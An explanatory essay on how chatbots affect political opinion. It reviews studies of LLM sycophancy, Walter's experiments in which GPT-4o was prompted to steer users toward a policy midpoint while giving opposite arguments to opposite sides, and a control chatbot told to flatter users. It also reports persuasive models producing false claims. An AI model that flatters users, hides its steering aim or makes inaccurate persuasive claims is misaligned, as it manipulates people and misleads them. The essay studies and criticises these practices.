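A reading-balance display gives people feedback on their own habits instead of labelling each article. In *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013) built one for everyday browsing. It showed a figure on a tightrope, in danger of falling if the user visited too many liberal or too many conservative sites that week. Compared with a control group, users' reading became slightly more balanced, equivalent to one or two extra visits a week to opposing sites or five to ten to centrist ones.

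That is a respectable result for a small icon, but it probably wouldn't reduce hostility much. Levy's Facebook experiment also increased visits to opposing outlets but had only a tiny effect on affective polarisation. Another limitation is that the display classified whole sites, so a conservative column in a liberal newspaper counted as liberal reading.

Few people may want such a tool. An earlier version worked only with links from Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote on stories. Of the 178 people who installed it, only six read enough articles in three months to complete the experiment.

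A chatbot could give similar feedback in conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could point out when someone has read mostly one side and offer a different question to try. It could also begin with common ground, so that the opposing view feels less threatening. People are less averse to AI opponents than to human ones, which might help, but a user who dislikes being challenged can still end the conversation.

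### Four remedies and their costs

Each remedy makes the system less useful to someone or takes some control away from the user:

| Remedy | Cost in usefulness | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question neutrally | Someone preparing one side of a debate gets material they don't need | The system answers a question the user didn't ask |
| Add a counterpoint | Answers get longer, and settled questions may look open | Users can't hear one side alone |
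| Switch memory off for political questions | Users must repeat relevant facts, such as where they live | Low, if users can switch it back on |
| Let users choose | Those who most dislike a challenge will probably choose less of it | None, if users know the setting exists |

Rewording has the best evidence. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success, whereas giving them broader results made them more likely to update their beliefs. This worked with both a search engine and a chatbot, but the topics were caffeine and how thinking abilities change with age, and people may resist more on abortion or guns. Broader results could also include more false claims, a risk Leung raises in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*.

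A model can also do the rewording internally. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far a user's hint changes a model's answer to a yes-or-no question:

S = log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

P₁ is the share of questions the model answers "yes" when the user hints at yes, and P₂ is the share when the user hints at no. If these are 80% and 20%, the model is four times as likely to say yes after a hint at yes, and S is about 0.6. An S of 0 means hints make no difference. On contested debate questions, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 3 scored about 0.65.

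Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some of them worse. Models did better when they considered what they would answer if the user had hinted at the opposite, then what they would answer with no hint. This brought most models' sycophancy close to 0. However, Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against users' hints, leaned further against them. The test allowed only one-word answers, so designers would need to check whether the method makes longer answers more balanced.

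Some users already reword their questions. One person in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends asking for "benefits and drawbacks" without hinting at the answer you want. This doesn't reduce users' autonomy, but it only helps people who realise they have been asking leading questions.

A chatbot can easily add a counterpoint the user didn't request, but the counterpoint has to be substantial. ChatGPT's answers still shifted beliefs in the direction of the query when they briefly acknowledged the other side, while a chatbot that challenges people throughout risks seeming biased. One or two strong facts from the other side may be a reasonable compromise. If the question is settled, the chatbot should correct the user's mistake and leave out the counterpoint.

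Switching memory off would remove a small slant but make some answers much less useful. A user who asks how a new law affects their health insurance wants the chatbot to remember their job and state, and it is hard to say whether that question is political. A better design would keep practical facts and exclude anything the system has inferred about the user's party or opinions. Some slant might remain, because a model can often infer someone's politics from their job and address.

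Letting users choose respects their wishes, but it helps least with people who avoid the other side. In Liu and colleagues' news experiment, some readers used the controls to make their news more extreme. The default also matters a great deal, because many people never change their settings. A sensible default would be to reword a leading question neutrally, show the user the new wording and answer that, with a one-sided answer available at a click. This would alert users who hadn't noticed that their question was slanted, and would delay someone preparing for a debate by a second or two.

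## Balance versus steering people towards the middle

Rewording a leading question or adding a fact from the other side still leaves users to make up their own minds. A designer could go further and build a chatbot that tries to argue people out of their opinions. Such a chatbot succeeds only if people's views become more moderate, whereas a balanced answer about background checks succeeds if readers understand both cases, even if nobody changes position. The large AI companies' rules on even-handedness would generally forbid this kind of chatbot, but researchers have tested the idea.

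### A chatbot that argues for the midpoint

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans in December 2024 what the next US government should do about support for Ukraine. The seven answers ranged from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The midpoint (4) was to keep support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who had already chosen it.

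About half of the participants then spent six minutes with a version of GPT-4o whose instructions were to persuade them to choose the midpoint. Walter supplied it with fact-checked arguments, which depended on the side the participant started from:

| Subject | For people who wanted less support | For people who wanted more support |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | US aid is only about 0.35% of a year's GDP | The US has already provided about $175 billion |
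| Spending at home | A lack of political will holds it back, not aid to Ukraine | The aid money could go towards roads, schools and bridges |
| Escalation | There is very little risk if support stays the same | More support could draw NATO into a wider war |
| Moral duty | Help Ukrainians who have fled or been injured | End the dying through negotiation |

The two cost figures also measure different things. The $175 billion alone would be about 0.7% of American GDP, twice the share in the other argument.

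The control group talked with a chatbot that Walter calls neutral, but its instructions were to validate participants' opinions and make them more confident.

Afterwards, 32.8% of the people who had talked with the steering chatbot were closer to the midpoint than before, compared with 9.1% of the control group. Most people in both groups did not change their answers. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, reports that the average distance from the midpoint fell from 2.04 points to 1.60 in the steered group and from 2.05 to 2.00 in the control group. The paper describes the result as a fall of 20 percentage points, but it is a relative difference of 20% between the two groups' final distances (1.60 and 2.00).

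Some of that difference may come from the control group, whose chatbot kept telling people they were right. Extreme answers tend to soften when people are asked again, as they did in Hruschka and Appel's control group, and the chatbot's agreement could have prevented this. Steering might therefore have a smaller effect when compared with no conversation.

About a month later, 551 participants answered the question again in what looked like an unrelated survey. The steered group was still about 1.6 points from the midpoint, while the control group had moved to about 1.8. The difference had roughly halved but was still significant (p = 0.032). This is fairly good evidence that people had not just been agreeing out of politeness with a chatbot that told them which answer it thought best.

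The steering chatbot did not make people feel significantly warmer towards those who disagreed with them, although people reported understanding the other side slightly better. They enjoyed the conversation less than the control group did, and trusted the chatbot less.

### No better than a page of text

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, was about whether the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. According to the paper, it had 838 participants, although the three groups add up to 847. Some talked with a steering chatbot, some talked with a person from the opposite side who would earn $1 for changing the participant's answer, and the rest read a list of arguments.

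| Format | Change in distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|
| Text | −0.243 |
| Chatbot | −0.144 |
| Paid human persuader | −0.095, not significant |

None of the differences between formats was statistically significant, so the text's advantage may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the chatbot worked better. People enjoyed the chatbot most and thought it dealt best with their individual concerns, but this doesn't seem to have made it more persuasive. All participants received some form of persuasion, so part of each change could again be ordinary drift.

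It is unclear whether the text gave arguments for both sides or only one. Walter describes it as the list that the human persuaders saw, which had five arguments for each side, but the thesis also describes it as containing five arguments, which would be one side's. If readers saw all ten, a balanced page moved people towards the middle about as well as a chatbot designed to push them there, and there would be little reason to prefer steering.

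Other studies have had mixed results on whether conversation makes arguments more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailored messages and interactive arguments were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than 200-word messages, but Walter's text was full of statistics, so differences in the amount of information may explain much of the disagreement.

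Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but Walter's chatbot had less effect in conversations where it used more arguments. Walter suspects that it argued too much. Alternatively, stubborn users may have kept objecting, which led the chatbot to give more arguments.

### Where is the middle?

On a political question, the midpoint depends on how someone words the question and its answers. Suppose a survey asks what share of the US federal budget goes to foreign aid, which has typically been about 1%:

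| Range of answers | Midpoint | What a midpoint chatbot would do to someone who says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 60% | 30% | Argue that the share is much higher |
| 0% to 2% | 1% | Leave them alone |

The person has the same accurate belief both times, but the first set of answers makes them look like an extremist. In that case, the chatbot would make them more moderate by leading them to a false belief.

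Ukraine policy has no single correct answer, but its midpoint is just as changeable. If a new government halved the aid, "keep the current level" would mean half as much. An interface that steers people towards the middle could then show a voter whose preferred amount never changed arguments for more aid one year and for less the next.

In the September 2025 version of the paper, Walter acknowledges that this choice of midpoint is debatable but gives two reasons for it. The first is that people tend to prefer the status quo, which explains why the midpoint is popular but doesn't show that it is right. The second, better reason is that the midpoint would have been the most common answer if the experiment had not excluded the people who chose it. However, this makes the target whatever view is already most common.

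Walter contrasts this with research on conspiracy theories, where evidence can show which view to steer people towards. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence against it, and their belief fell by about 20%. That chatbot was steering people too, but anyone can check the view it steered them towards against the evidence. Someone who believes that the moon landings were fake should end up rejecting that belief, not half-accepting it.

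### Less certain, but not necessarily more moderate

A chatbot can also make people less sure of their opinions without bringing them to any particular position. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026), 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen or weaken their view on an issue such as housing or immigration, or discussed something apolitical. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could increase it.

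Sevi and Mekik appear to describe the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, with 1,293 people who took part in both surveys. They report that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points and call the effects modest.

The failure to strengthen beliefs probably doesn't generalise, because Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots did make people more certain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot that supported a person's preferred candidate also strengthened that preference.

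A designer would want to lower the confidence of people with rigid beliefs, and doing so avoids having to choose a midpoint. But it is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A chatbot that makes everyone 4 points less sure also lowers the confidence of people who have good evidence for their beliefs.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that AI models made while trying to persuade people, and rated 81% of them as accurate. The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points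 out of 100 and get 30% of its claims wrong, compared with an average of 16% across their experiments.

False claims do not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims. A designer could therefore restrict a chatbot to checked facts, and the chatbot would probably lose persuasive power only because it would have fewer claims to make.

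The errors can also be more common on one side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries tested, the United States, Canada and Poland. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A company that gave both sides' chatbots the same instructions could still misinform one side's listeners more.

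Fact-checking does not solve the whole problem. David Rand, who worked on both of these studies, told The Good Men Project that arguments made from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Walter's chatbot, for example, had checked arguments that aid to Ukraine is cheap and checked arguments that it is expensive, and each participant was meant to hear only one set. By the published counts, about 23% of the chatbot's arguments in the immigration chats were also not on Walter's list.

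Chatbots can shift people's opinions even when no one intends them to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which factually accurate summaries of history, written in answer to neutral questions, shifted readers' opinions. So designers can avoid steering people towards a chosen position, even though they can't avoid influencing them altogether.

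### Is depolarisation the wrong aim?

A society can be polarised because one group is demanding rights that another group denies it. In a hypothetical 1960 survey about school segregation in the United States, with answers from "keep it everywhere" to "abolish it now", the midpoint would have been something like slow or partial desegregation. A chatbot that moved people towards that midpoint would have won some concessions from segregationists, but it would also have persuaded civil rights campaigners to stop asking for equal treatment. This would have reduced polarisation while making Black children wait longer for desegregated schools.

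The communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor have made this kind of objection to research on polarisation and social media. They think it pays too little attention to inequality between groups. In their view, treating both sides of such a conflict as equally responsible for the division can favour the status quo. Walter's first experiment literally favoured the status quo, since its target was the existing policy.

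Defenders of depolarisation have some good replies. Walter argues that extreme polarisation makes democratic compromise difficult, so reducing it can benefit everyone. On many questions, such as the level of a fuel tax, neither side is demanding basic rights and compromise is respectable. People can also become less hostile without giving up their position, as they did after talking with Kim and colleagues' chatbots. They can still campaign without thinking that every opponent is wicked. Anyone who wants a chatbot to favour the just side has to decide which side that is, so rejecting the midpoint still leaves the problem of choosing a target.

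The objection seems decisive against using the midpoint as a general target. It is weaker against correcting false beliefs about opponents or explaining their reasons fairly. But even a design that only reduces hostility can place a heavy burden on people whose rights are at stake, since it encourages them to feel warmer towards those who would take those rights away. A designer can't simply justify that burden as necessary to protect democracy, because warmer feelings have not reliably made people more supportive of democracy.

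The objection also partly applies to balanced presentation. Two equal columns on segregation would have made it look like a matter of taste. A better answer would have described what segregation's supporters believed and what it did to the children who lived under it.

### Consent and political power

Walter told participants in advance that they would discuss politics with an AI, and taking part was voluntary. The chatbot had instructions to say openly that it thought the moderate position was best. But users could not see those instructions or know that people on the other side were hearing the opposite case.

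Other experiments have hidden more from their participants. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes one in which 299 Democrats and Republicans used a neutral, liberal or conservative model without being told that it might be biased. Researchers can explain such deception afterwards, but users of an ordinary product might never find out about it.

Walter's defence is that hearing arguments against one's beliefs in an experiment is no riskier than hearing them in any political conversation. That is true of the individual arguments, but a friend who argues against aid to Ukraine normally believes what they say and doesn't argue for it with someone else. People judge a speaker partly by what the speaker stands for, and Walter's participants could not do that properly. Covert steering therefore withholds information that people need to decide how far to trust an argument, even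 if every argument is sound.

Whoever chooses the target also gains political power. Walter notes in the thesis that some participants who began by fully supporting Ukraine supported it less after the conversation, and warns that hostile governments could use the same technique. They would not need the best models to do so, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies and it became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even if a company promises not to steer its users, others can still use AI to steer people.

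Some researchers think these fears are exaggerated. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from experiments in which people are paid to talk about politics for several minutes. The prediction is less reassuring about a chatbot that people already use for other things, because their questions about history or the news could give it a chance to influence their political views.

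### Disclosure, choice, published prompts and audits

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from its influence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment where some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an expert. Belief in conspiracies fell by about 12 percentage points on average, whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the AI's aim is more useful, but it doesn't remove the effect either. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters still moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking with a chatbot that supported her.

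Disclosure is still worthwhile, because people can't consent to something they don't know about. For Walter's chatbot, an honest notice would say that it is designed to get the user to support the current level of aid, and that it gives opposite arguments to people on the other side. None of these experiments tested such a notice. It might make the chatbot much less persuasive, which would suggest that some of its effect had depended on people not knowing.

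Consent is stronger when users choose a depolarisation tool themselves. Walter mentions the Depolarization Dōjō, a tool from the American citizens' group Braver Angels, in which members practise difficult political conversations with AI personas and get coaching. People who open it know what it is for, but it will mostly attract those who already want to get on with their opponents. A general chatbot could offer a similar mode, as long as it is off until the user turns it on.

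Publishing the instructions lets outsiders see what a system is meant to do. Walter published the prompts for the Ukraine experiment in full, so readers can see that the "neutral" chatbot was supposed to flatter people. But a model's behaviour also depends on its training, and the instructions don't show those effects. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive and made considerably more false claims.

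Outside auditors could test the finished system, but the usual test of even-handedness, which compares how well a system treats each side, might miss steering. Walter's chatbot could pass that test because it gave both sides detailed arguments in the same friendly tone. Auditors would also need to check whether the system tells different users contradictory things, and survey users before and after they use it to see whether their opinions converge on one answer. They would have to repeat these checks whenever the company changed the model.

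An audit of this kind could show that a chatbot is moving people towards the existing level of aid, but not whether that level is right. If a designer has a preferred answer to a question like that, the fairest course is to argue for it openly, like any other campaigner, and keep it out of a product people use for information.
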